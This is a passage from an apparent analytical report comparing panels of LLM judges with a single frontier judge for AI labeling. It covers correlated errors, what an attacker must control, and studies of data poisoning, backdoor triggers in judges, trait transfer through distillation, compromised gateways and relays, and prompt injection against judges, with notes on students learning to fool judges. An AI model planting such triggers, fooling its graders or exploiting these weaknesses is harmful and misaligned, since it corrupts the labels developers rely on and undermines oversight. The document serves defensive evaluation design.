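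Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a standard method to estimate each judge's reliability from the votes alone, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the actual vote and a vote among independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%.

Mixing developers helped only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that even judges of quite different design repeat each other's errors.

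Kohli's figures also help show which of the two voting models suits a panel of different judges. The nine judges were right on 67.5% of MNLI items on average, with a correlation of 0.391. From these numbers, the beta-binomial model predicts that all nine will be right on 28.8% of items and all nine wrong on 4.7%, close to the actual 29.0% and 5.1%. The shared-verdict model predicts 28.2% and 12.7%, which is far too many unanimous mistakes. The beta-binomial model also predicts that at least five judges will be right on 71% of items, compared with 79% for the shared-verdict model. The actual vote was right on 72.0%, though four votes could sometimes win because there were three possible labels. This is one dataset, but it suggests that 82.5% is a safer planning figure than 85.8% for the three judges in the example.

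### Where the two studies disagree

Verga and colleagues list every judge separately, and their panel beats each of its members on two of the five question-answering datasets and on Chatbot Arena. Kohli misreads this comparison when trying to reconcile the two results, and suggests that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which a panel beats easily.

The two studies' results are more similar than their titles suggest. In both, the vote is usually about as accurate as the panel's best member, sometimes slightly more and sometimes less. The large exception is Kohli's result on SNLI, where the panel trails its best member by 6.5 points. Verga and colleagues compared their panel with an outside judge that performed poorly on their task, while Kohli compared a panel with its own strongest member.

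Kohli's judges were of similar strength, with error rates between 28.2% and 35.6% on MNLI, and the panel included the single judge it was compared with. The results show that voting adds little to a group of comparable models, but neither comparison directly tests a developer's choice between a frontier judge and a separate panel of three clearly weaker models. The high correlations are a reason to doubt the panel there too.

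Picking the best judge also requires trusted labels, as Kohli acknowledges. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. A developer who chose Claude for MNLI because of its RewardBench result would have had 68.3% accuracy, almost four points below the panel. Choosing the best of nine judges and reporting its score on the same items also slightly overstates its accuracy, though not by enough to explain the gap on SNLI. For a developer with no labels, a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge. This benefit matters much less once the developer has built a test set, because a few hundred labels are enough to distinguish judges that differ by ten points.

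Ambiguous items account for a small part of the overlap in the judges' errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel of nine was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, moderate and high disagreement among people, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from the high-disagreement group. On those items, an answer counted as an error may be a reasonable minority reading.

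### Newer, smaller and more specialized panels

Later models show the same pattern. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the exercise with 32 judges from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the same three kinds of ChaosNLI item, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's measure.

Li and colleagues did find that the choice of members matters. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements raised the vote's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, even though the new judges ranked between 11th and 32nd in individual accuracy. A weaker judge can help a panel more than a stronger one if it errs on different items from the other members. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

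The most direct evidence on small open-weight judges comes from *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026). It tested how accurately 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters could judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct, given the reference answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 was the best single judge, with 89.55% accuracy. The paper also tested all ten three-judge panels that can be drawn from the top five models. The best panel reached 89.61%, a gain well within the margin of error, and the worst reached 88.82%. Two of the best panel's three members were versions of Phi-4. When judges debated before voting, no debate matched the accuracy of its strongest participant working alone.

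Voting brings no larger gains when judges predict human preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked eight judges to compare pairs of chatbot answers containing advertising and predict which answer people would prefer, with ties allowed. The majority vote was right on 47.87% of items in one version of the test and 50.43% in the other, compared with 48.14% and 50.32% for the best single judge. A Qwen3 judge with 8 billion parameters did better than the whole panel after training on human preferences, so a developer with spare human labels may gain more accuracy by training one small judge than by adding seven judges without that training.

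*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations...* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on safety items, which are closer to what a developer would worry about. The researchers wrote 16 messages in the voice of people with psychosis, based on published case descriptions, and collected replies from four chatbots. Three AI judges answered seven yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the user's delusion. The researchers compared each judge's 448 answers with the consensus of two human raters. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.56 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 0.74 for the three judges' majority vote.

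The vote was far better than the average member, at 0.66, and about as good as the best. This shows that two weaker judges can vote alongside a strong one without making the result much worse, which matters for mixed panels. It is weak evidence for a panel of only weak judges, because Gemini, the strong judge, had one of the three votes. The 448 judgments also cover only 16 messages, and the human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

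Voting reduces a bias more when only one judge has it. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open-weight model families each favored answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. On a panel with one judge per family, the other judges can outvote the one that favors its own family. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of two to five judges that rated sentiment and toxicity. Adding the second judge reduced average bias the most, and adding a fourth or fifth reduced it little.

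### When a weaker panel can beat a strong judge

These figures cover only clean items, on which no judge is following a trigger. A vote of three weaker judges matches a frontier judge that is right on 90% of items if each weaker judge is right on 80.4% and their errors are unrelated. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, each has to be right on 84.6% in the shared-verdict model and 87.9% in the beta-binomial model. At the correlations Kohli measured, three judges can therefore make up an accuracy gap of perhaps two to five points.

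Five judges that are each 80% accurate could also beat the frontier judge, but only if their correlation were below about 0.3 in the shared-verdict model, or about 0.1 in the beta-binomial model. The lowest correlation among the 36 pairs of judges in Kohli's panel was 0.16.

Whether the gap between weaker and stronger judges is small enough for a vote to close depends on the task. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found 67.8% accuracy for Qwen3 32B and 90.0% for GLM-5.1. Three judges as accurate as Qwen3 32B would reach only 75.6% even if their errors were unrelated, still far below GLM-5.1. The gap is smaller on the phone-agent recordings that Wang, Gu and colleagues used, where two open-weight judges scored about 85%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.0% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.9%. Three judges as accurate as the open-weight ones, with an error correlation of 0.4, would reach 87% to 90%, which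 is above Claude Sonnet 4.5 but below Gemini 3 Flash.

A panel can also beat a strong judge that has a systematic weakness the panel's members lack. If the strong judge always prefers a long bad answer to a short good one, almost any panel without that preference will do better on such items. GPT-4's tendency to overthink in the study by Verga and colleagues was a milder case, and a better prompt removed much of it. A better prompt is therefore worth trying before adding judges.

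Voting removes mistakes that only one judge makes and keeps those that most judges share. If the remaining errors were random, a panel at 82.5% accuracy would need about 1.5 times as many items as a judge at 90% to give the student an equally clear signal, compared with 1.78 times for one weak judge. But shared errors are likely to follow a pattern, such as a common liking for confident answers, and labeling more items would not average that out.

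A developer with a trusted test set can record every candidate's verdict on each item and count how often each possible trio's majority is right, instead of choosing between the two voting models. In Kohli's data, the estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 items. Comparing many trios on the same labels will make the winner look better than it is, so the developer should choose the panel on half of the labels and compare it with the strong judge on the other half.

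## Counting what an attacker must control

The accuracy figures for panels assume that nobody has tampered with the judges. A panel protects against tampering by requiring an attacker to control more votes. With three judges and a majority vote, the attacker needs two. That should take two separate compromises, but one is enough if it affects two judges at once, which could happen even if all three judges carry different company names.

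### Finding the footprint

To count what an attacker must control, a developer first lists everything that would change a judge's verdicts if altered. The list includes the company that trained the model, any base model or teacher model it was derived from, anyone who later fine-tuned or compressed it, and the file or hosting service that delivers it. Al Masoud and colleagues also treat things around the model as parts of the judge, such as the instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and the code that turns raw output into a label. For a panel, the list also includes the script that counts the votes.

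The developer then notes which judges each entry reaches. If entry $c$ reaches the set of judges $J(c)$, the footprint of a panel of $k$ judges is the size of the smallest set of entries $S$ for which

$$\Bigl|\bigcup_{c\in S}J(c)\Bigr|>\frac{k}{2}$$

The count is the smallest number of entries that together reach more than half the judges. The vote-counting script decides the label directly, so it counts as reaching every judge.

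A hypothetical panel has three open-weight judges: one of Alibaba's Qwen models, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from its own R1 model, and one of Meta's Llama models that DeepSeek trained the same way. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions that DeepSeek used this method, called distillation, to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller Qwen models and some Llama models.

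| Entry | Judge 1: Qwen | Judge 2: DeepSeek's Qwen | Judge 3: DeepSeek's Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | yes | yes | |
| DeepSeek | | yes | yes |
| Meta | | | yes |
| Downloaded files | file 1 | file 2 | file 3 |
| Software that passes on all calls | yes | yes | yes |
| Labeling prompt | yes | yes | yes |
| Vote-counting script | yes | yes | yes |

Three developers are behind this panel, but an attacker needs to compromise only one, either Alibaba or DeepSeek, to control a majority of the judges. An attacker inside Alibaba could control judges 1 and 2, and one inside DeepSeek could control judges 2 and 3. Replacing judge 2 with a model unrelated to all three companies would raise the number of developers an attacker must compromise to two.

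An attacker who controlled any item in the last three rows would still affect every judge. A single judge also depends on a prompt, some software and a script that records its labels, so these rows add about the same risk to every design. It makes sense to count them separately, because the developer can guard them directly and because counting them with the other rows would hide the difference between a good panel and a bad one.

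Some entries are also harder to attack than others, and the count doesn't reflect this. Editing a prompt file may take one stolen password, while altering a large company's weights before release probably takes an insider.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose attackers compromise each judge independently with probability $p$. They then control at least two of three judges with probability $3p^2-2p^3$, which is the voting formula with compromised judges in place of correct ones. If $p$ is 5%, this probability is 0.73%, compared with 5% for a single judge of the same kind.

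However, the alternative to the panel is usually a better-guarded frontier judge. If the frontier judge's risk is 1%, the panel is safer only if each weaker judge's risk is below about 5.9%. If the frontier judge's risk is 0.1%, each weaker judge's risk must be below about 1.8%. All these percentages are illustrative, not measured.

A common cause is anything that compromises all the judges at once. If it occurs with probability $c$, the panel's risk becomes

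$$c+(1-c)(3p^2-2p^3)$$

| Each judge's own risk | Majority of three | Three, with a 1% common cause | Majority of five | Five, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 1.0% | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.73% | 1.7% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.86% | 1.8% |

A common cause with a 1% probability raises the risk of the three-judge panel, at 5% per judge, from 0.73% to 1.7%. Adding judges can't bring the risk below 1%. The three-judge panel is safer than a frontier judge with a 1% risk only if the probability of the common cause is below about 0.28%.

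That comparison assumes that the common cause does not affect the frontier judge. If it does, that judge's risk rises from 1% to about 2%, and the panel is still slightly safer. A developer choosing a panel should therefore worry about causes that affect the panel's members but not the frontier judge, such as a base model that only the weaker judges share.

Assuming that judges are compromised independently is optimistic even when they have no technical link. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable attacker targets the project, and that this attacker would have a separate 50% chance of corrupting each judge. Each judge's risk is still 5%. But the attacker, if there is one, would corrupt a majority of three judges half the time, so the panel's risk is also 5% and requiring a second vote does not reduce it. By contrast, two unrelated attackers who each corrupt one judge probably use different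 triggers and want different labels, so their votes rarely combine.

A panel of three is also more likely than a single judge to contain at least one compromised member (14.3% against 5%). Usually only one member is compromised, and it can change the panel's verdict only when an honest judge happens to err in the same direction. Experiments with corrupted panels can measure how often this happens.

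### Poisoned web text and shared base weights

Developers train their models on much of the same public web, so one batch of planted pages could reach every member of a panel. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is the best-known test of such poisoning. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Training on these documents made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

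A hundred documents weren't enough to poison the models, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

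A useful attack on a judge has to produce a valid verdict for the wrong answer. Gibberish would work poorly because the developer's software couldn't read a verdict from it, and someone would notice. Anthropic says in its account of the study by Souly and colleagues that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. The study also didn't test whether the trigger survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

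Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then gave the models clean post-training. With an ordinary-looking trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest, which had 0.6 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model. A judge usually labels an item once, so rates based on 32 attempts overstate how often an attack on it would succeed.

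Hu and colleagues' main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens (word fragments), while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000. When Hu and colleagues' poisoning rate was only 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes obeyed the trigger. The poisoned models never issued the attacker's command on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, and their scores on general benchmarks stayed within a point of the clean models', so testing a judge on clean items would have missed the tampering.

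*BiasTrojan* is more directly relevant to judges. Its abstract reports that a few hundred biased examples turned six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters into biased judges, and that the bias persisted through extensive further training.

These experiments measure how well poisoning works on a model trained on the poisoned pages. For a panel, the relevant probability is that the same pages get past several developers' filters and plant the same preference in all their models. The experiments don't measure that probability, and any figure for it is a guess.

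An attacker needs less luck when judges share a base model. If two companies fine-tune the same tampered weights, both start with the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the trigger survived all three stages of clean post-training, with success rates of 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% after successive stages. Souly and colleagues found that a different trigger, which switched the model's language, slowly weakened under further clean training. Fine-tuning by separate companies may sometimes make judges more independent, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The Qwen3-based judges that the Allen Institute, NVIDIA and Shopee used should count as one entry in the table, not three.

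### A shared teacher

Models with unrelated base weights can also share a teacher. How much of a teacher's tampering passes to its students depends on what the students copy. Mansurov and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, with a success rate of 99% to 100%. They then trained students from the same model family on the teachers' output for prompts without the trigger.

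Students that learned from the teacher's written output refused at most 3% of triggered requests. Other students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. When the training prompts were ordinary instructions, these students refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests, even though they had never seen an example of the trigger working.

A company that distills a competitor's hosted model usually gets only text, so on this evidence a secret trigger is unlikely to transfer to the new model. But Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a trigger made of common words did survive distillation through text.

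General leanings pass from teacher to student models more easily than triggers do. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) prompted a teacher to prefer owls and had it write nothing but number sequences. Students trained on these numbers named the owl as their favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The preference passed on only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is, tying it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights. However, in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) transferred a teacher's hidden leaning to students from other model families.

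It can be hard to tell which models share a teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, but DeepSeek's included tasks in which Claude graded answers against rubrics, to serve as a reward model. Fortune (2026) reported the account as an allegation, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. If it is accurate, a panel of DeepSeek, Kimi (Moonshot's model) and MiniMax judges shares Claude as a teacher, though their names don't suggest it, and adding Claude as a fourth judge would add less independence than it seems to. The more likely harm is shared errors and tastes, since the companies saw Claude's text but not its probabilities.

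### One gateway, one prompt, one government

Developers who use several hosted models often send every call through one gateway, a program that translates requests into each provider's format. Attackers got malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, twice in 2026. On March 24, two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM (2026). On October 21, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published another. LiteLLM said this version stole credentials and loaded tools that let an attacker run commands remotely.

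LiteLLM reported no altered answers in either case. But someone who can run commands on the machine that relays every verdict could also change the verdicts, so a panel of twenty judges would be no safer than a panel of three. A developer who had stayed on an earlier, known version would have avoided both incidents.

A gateway can accidentally change what the judges read without anyone noticing. For six days in July 2026, two LiteLLM versions moved certain instructions within requests sent to Claude through Amazon's cloud. The answers were still correct, and the only symptoms were a lower cache hit rate and a higher bill.

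Relays, which resell access to other companies' models, add an outside party. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten expensive ones gave answers that differed from the official model's. With so few relays, this gap could still be chance (p = 0.07). Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Each had either added hidden text to the prompt or changed the token accounting, and a customer can't tell which.

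Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertion in the 3,332 responses they screened. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a larger count, in which 9 of 428 such services (about 2%) inserted malicious commands for a coding agent to execute, and 18 abused customers' credentials. These are among the few actual frequencies for any of the common causes, but they describe attacks on programmers' computers, not on labels. For a panel, model substitution may be more likely. A relay that answers requests for two different models with the same cheap one turns two votes into one, without its operator intending to affect the labels.

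If every judge reads the same prompt file, an insider who can edit that file can bias the whole panel without compromising any judge. For example, they could add a line favoring answers that name a certain brand of ibuprofen, and every judge would follow it. The likelihood of this depends on the developer's staff and access rules, so a published rate would be of little use. Having a second person approve each change and storing the exact prompt with every label are both easy safeguards. Writing a separate prompt for each judge helps only if different people control the prompts.

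A government with power over several developers, whether in Washington or Beijing, could in principle order all of them to tamper with their models. Any estimate of how likely this is would be a guess. Shared censorship is a milder form of the problem and easier to document. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to produce censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If several developers under one government do the same, their judges will share a bias on those topics, and voting will not remove it. Unlike a secret trigger, this bias affects a whole subject, which a developer can name in advance and test with a few hundred items. All ten judges in Yang and colleagues' comparison came from Chinese developers, so one government has power over the developers of any panel picked from that list.

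### Downloaded files and hosted models

A developer can download an open-weight model and use the same copy from the first label to the last. To detect changes, the developer can record a checksum, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered it. A matching checksum only proves that the file is the one the supplier published. LiteLLM's October release shows this limit, because the compromised pipeline also signed the release.

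Downloading a model also exposes the developer to people other than its maker. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and upload the result under a similar name. Planting a trigger in a model takes little training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in roughly 800 copies of six open-weight models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, using fewer than 3,000 training examples for each kind of attack.

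Some of these copies closely resemble a compromised judge. They labeled messages as safe or unsafe, and the word "pls" was meant to make them label a harmful message as safe. In the strongest version for each model, the trigger worked on 100% of harmful messages for three of the six models, and on 96%, 70% and 15% for the others. Without the trigger, the same copies mislabeled between 0% and 14% of them.

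A developer who has the weights can search for triggers, but the search is unreliable. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one.

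Even the first result overstates how well the search works, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger among the candidates. They also knew which behavior to look for, while someone checking a judge would have to guess whether the attacker cares about a drug brand, a politician or a programming library. In one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates also flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative, though the model was visibly unfit for use. A search through single tokens cannot find a trigger that is a topic rather than a fixed word.

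The search takes 3.6 million verdicts per judge, about twenty times the number of labels in Anthropic's harmlessness set. This is feasible with a small model run on one's own machines, but a hosted judge at a cent per verdict would cost $36,000. Checking every pair of tokens would take 24,000 times as many verdicts.

Ordinary benchmarks helped a little in detecting the tampering. The tampered copies' average scores stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean copies' averages, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues could see this because they had trained a clean counterpart for each tampered copy. A developer who downloads a stranger's fine-tuned model has no counterpart to compare it with, which is a good reason to get the original file from the model's maker instead.

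The company that builds a closed model keeps the weights, and it has money and strong commercial reasons to protect them. This is the main argument for assigning a frontier judge a risk of 1% and a downloaded one 5%. The argument is plausible, but the figures rest on judgment rather than measurement, and a model downloaded directly from a careful developer may deserve a lower figure than one from an unknown uploader.

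A customer of a hosted model can't inspect its weights or compute their checksum. The company can also replace the model without changing its name, perhaps for harmless reasons such as cost, and the labels before and after the change will come from different judges. Wu and colleagues found that 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model started or stopped differing from the official service within 11 to 18 days. Their figures cover only resellers, so we can only guess how often developers silently change their own hosted models.

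A developer can watch for such changes by sending the judge the same 500 items every week. If an unchanged judge normally reverses 3% of its verdicts between runs, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, so a week with 8% reversals would stand out. The check detects a replaced model but misses a new trigger unless one of the 500 items contains it. Storing the date, the model's stated version and the gateway's version with each label takes almost no effort and lets the developer remove the affected labels if a supplier later reports a break-in.

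## Tests of panels with corrupted or attacked members

An attacker who has altered one judge still has to change the panel's label, and counting the judges an attack reaches doesn't show how often that succeeds. Most of the experimental evidence comes from tests of single corrupted judges, which at least show how much effect one bad vote can have.

### What one corrupted judge does

Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to grade answers from 1 to 5. An adversary's model put a one-token trigger in every answer. Poisoning 1% of the judge's training data raised the adversary's model's average grade on 80 prompts from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gave it the top grade 81% of the time.

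That result assumes an attacker who can pick the training examples and rewrite their grades, such as someone who uploads a finished judge for others to download. An attacker who could only plant text, for example on web pages that a developer later collects, did much worse even after poisoning 10% of the data. With a rare word as the trigger, this attacker's average grade rose from 1.3 to 2.3, and the share of top grades stayed at about 1%. With a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger, the attacker gained nothing.

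The stronger attack worked on judges from three model families. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral judge on the same training set, 10% of which was poisoned. The judges then gave triggered answers the top grade 90%, 79% and 94% of the time, respectively. They were tested only individually, but a panel of the three that takes the median grade would have given the top grade to at least 81% of the triggered answers. This is because an average of 2.63 judges gave each answer the top grade, which is possible only if at least two of them agreed on it that often. A fine-tuning dataset that all the judges share therefore belongs in the table of things an attacker might control, even if the base models have nothing in common.

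Clean test items would have exposed some of these judges but not others. The Mistral judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers was 42.5% before the strongest attack and 45.0% after it, so clean items would have missed that attack. Tong and colleagues also poisoned a judge that compares pairs of answers, which is closer to most AI labeling. The attacker's model then won 95% of its comparisons, up from 22.5%, but the judge's agreement on clean pairs fell from 79% to 54%, a drop that even a small test set would reveal.

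Two repairs worked well against the rare-word trigger. Further training on clean data cut the share of top grades from 94% to 6%, and averaging the weights of two poisoned judges cut it to zero. Averaging requires judges with the same base model, so it works for a developer who fine-tunes their own judges, but it can't combine judges from different developers.

*BiasTrojan* reports a less encouraging result for further training, which did not remove the planted biases. The judges had been trained on a few hundred examples that concentrated biases already found in ordinary text, such as deference to authority or majority opinion, and they also applied these biases to subjects outside the examples. This kind of corruption may be harder for a panel to outvote than a secret trigger, because honest judges often have the same leanings. If a judge has been altered to defer even more to authority,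 an honest judge could supply the second vote for its answer.

### One large judge against three small ones

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) is the most direct test of judge size against the number of judges. Researchers at Amazon Web Services used 13 open-weight judges with 4 to 675 billion parameters. For the main result, the judges rated 1,000 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, that people had also rated. The researchers then corrupted 30% of each judge's responses by setting each of the five ratings to 0 or 4 at random. They measured the root-mean-square error of the final ratings against the human ones.

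| Design | Total parameters | Error with 30% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 alone | 675 billion | 1.55 |
| Three small judges, plain average | 38 billion | about 1.45 |
| Three small judges, outlier-resistant rule | 38 billion | 1.18 |

The outlier-resistant rule, called the geometric median, gives little weight to a judge whose ratings as a whole are far from the others'. It accounts for most of the panel's advantage over the large judge. Averaging three judges' ratings lowered the error by about 0.10, and using the geometric median instead of the average lowered it by another 0.27.

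On clean data, the rule raised the error by at most 6.4% compared with averaging, and usually by about 1%. Since it also protects against corrupted judges, a developer whose judges give scores has little reason to average them. If the judges only choose between two answers, a majority vote already limits each judge's influence, so the rule offers no similar benefit.

Results varied with the data and the type of corruption. On a harder multilingual dataset, a panel with 89 billion parameters only matched a 671-billion-parameter judge. The resistant rule and the plain average differed by no more than 0.3 points when the corrupted ratings were mirror images of the correct ones, the case closest to a judge that reverses its verdicts. The paper's largest difference between the two rules, a factor of about 540, came from corrupted scores far outside the scale, which a range check would discard.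 Even the resistant rule had an error of about 9.2 in that case, on a scale from 0 to 4.

The bigger problem is that the corruption affected random items. If each of three judges independently has a 30% chance of giving a corrupted response, at least two do so on about 22% of items, compared with 30% for a single judge. Even on those items, the judges' random extreme ratings rarely agree, whereas an attacker who altered two judges would push both toward the same label.

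Unlike random corruption, a compromised judge gives corrupted scores on items the attacker chooses to trigger. If the attacker controls one judge of three, the other two stay honest on every triggered item, which is easier for the panel than the random test. If the attacker controls two, they outnumber the honest judge on every triggered item. No rule for combining the scores can help in that case because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, a corrupted majority can imitate any pattern of honest scores. The average error under random corruption therefore doesn't measure the panel's error in either case.

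The test also corrupted large and small judges at the same rate, although the usual argument for a frontier judge is that it is harder to corrupt. Small judges can be less reliable even without an attacker. On the multilingual dataset, the smallest judge gave unreadable output on 33% of items, compared with an average of 3.4% across the 13 judges. The main comparison included no proprietary frontier model.

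Acharya and colleagues found that the error fell sharply between one judge and three, and that a fourth made little difference. This result is useful for planning against random faults, but not against deliberate attacks. Going from three judges to five raises the number an attacker must control from two to three, and tests with random corruption don't measure that benefit.

### One compromised vote on chosen items

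A short calculation shows what to expect when an attacker controls one judge of three. Suppose the two honest judges are each right on 80% of items, with an error correlation of 0.4. The panel labels a triggered item correctly only if both of them are right, which has probability

$$0.8^2+0.4\times0.8\times0.2=0.704$$

The panel outputs the attacker's wrong label on 29.6% of triggered items, while the compromised judge working alone would output it on all of them. Correlated errors usually hurt a panel, but they help here because the two honest judges would both be right on only 64% of these items if their errors were unrelated.

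In a dataset with 183 triggered items, like the one considered for Anthropic's harmlessness data, about 54 labels (29.6%) would be wrong instead of all 183. The average training signal on those items would be about +0.41 (1 − 2 × 0.296) instead of −1, so a student would still learn mostly the correct labels, but more weakly.

An attacker who knows the honest judges' habits can do more damage by picking a subject on which they are often wrong. Suppose each honest judge is right only 60% of the time on that subject, perhaps because both favor confident answers. With the same correlation, both are right on 45.6% of items, and the signal falls to −0.09, so the attacker's single vote is enough to turn the student slightly in the wrong direction. The panel's accuracy on sensitive subjects, such as drug advice, therefore matters more for security than its overall accuracy.

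### Attacks through the text being judged

Some attacks need no access to any judge. In prompt injection, an answer contains text aimed at the judge, such as an instruction to award full marks. In AI labeling, such text could come from a document that the student quotes. The student could also learn to write whatever fools the judge, as students did in the experiments with weaker and stronger judges and again in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026).

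In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), Maloyan and Namiot report the main test of panels against prompt injection. They attacked five judges on four tasks, using 50 items from each. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or reversed its verdict in a comparison. Their four attacks ranged in complexity from a plain instruction to one that used an automated search to improve its wording.

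| Judge or panel | Plain instruction | Automated search | Range over four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% | 55.5–73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 72.3% | 48.7–72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 58.2% | 47.5–60.1% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% | 28.6–45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% | 25.3–42.9% |
| Three models, same architecture | 38.5% | 47.6% | 32.7–47.6% |
| Three models, mixed | 29.3% | 39.4% | 24.8–39.4% |
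| Five models, mixed | 18.7% | 26.8% | 15.3–26.8% |
| Seven models, mixed | 12.4% | 19.3% | 10.2–19.3% |

On these figures, mixed panels of five or seven models resisted attacks much better than any single judge. A mixed panel of three was about as resistant as Claude 3 Opus alone, and a panel of three models with the same architecture was less resistant. A developer who chose three weaker judges over one frontier judge would therefore gain little or no extra protection against attacks.

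The automated search's success also varied by task. On average across the single judges, it succeeded on 69% of items in a human-preference task and 52% in code review, so ordinary preference labeling is among the uses more vulnerable to attack. Maloyan and Namiot also found that attacks reversed comparisons less often than they shifted scores, which favors pairwise judging.

### Why the panel figures need caution

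The panels in the table probably included strong judges as well as weak ones. The paper's appendix lists settings for seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the panel of seven likely contained both. The panels also needed at least 60% agreement to reach a decision. For seven judges that means five votes, so an attack that won only four votes may have counted as a failure.

Voting also seems unlikely to have produced such low rates. The plain instruction fooled each of the three open-weight judges 58% to 67% of the time. If it fooled them independently, it would fool at least two of them on 67% of items, so the panel would be no safer than its weakest member.

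For all five judges in the table, the same calculation gives 49%, but *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports 18.7% for a mixed panel of five. If the panel consisted of these five judges, the attack would have to fool them on the same items much less often than chance would produce to give a rate that low.

In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) returns to these results and concedes that Condorcet's theorem doesn't explain them, because the strongest attack fools the open models more than half the time. Maloyan suggests that models with different architectures make less correlated errors. But the calculation above gives 49% even with completely unrelated errors, so lower correlation can't be the whole explanation.

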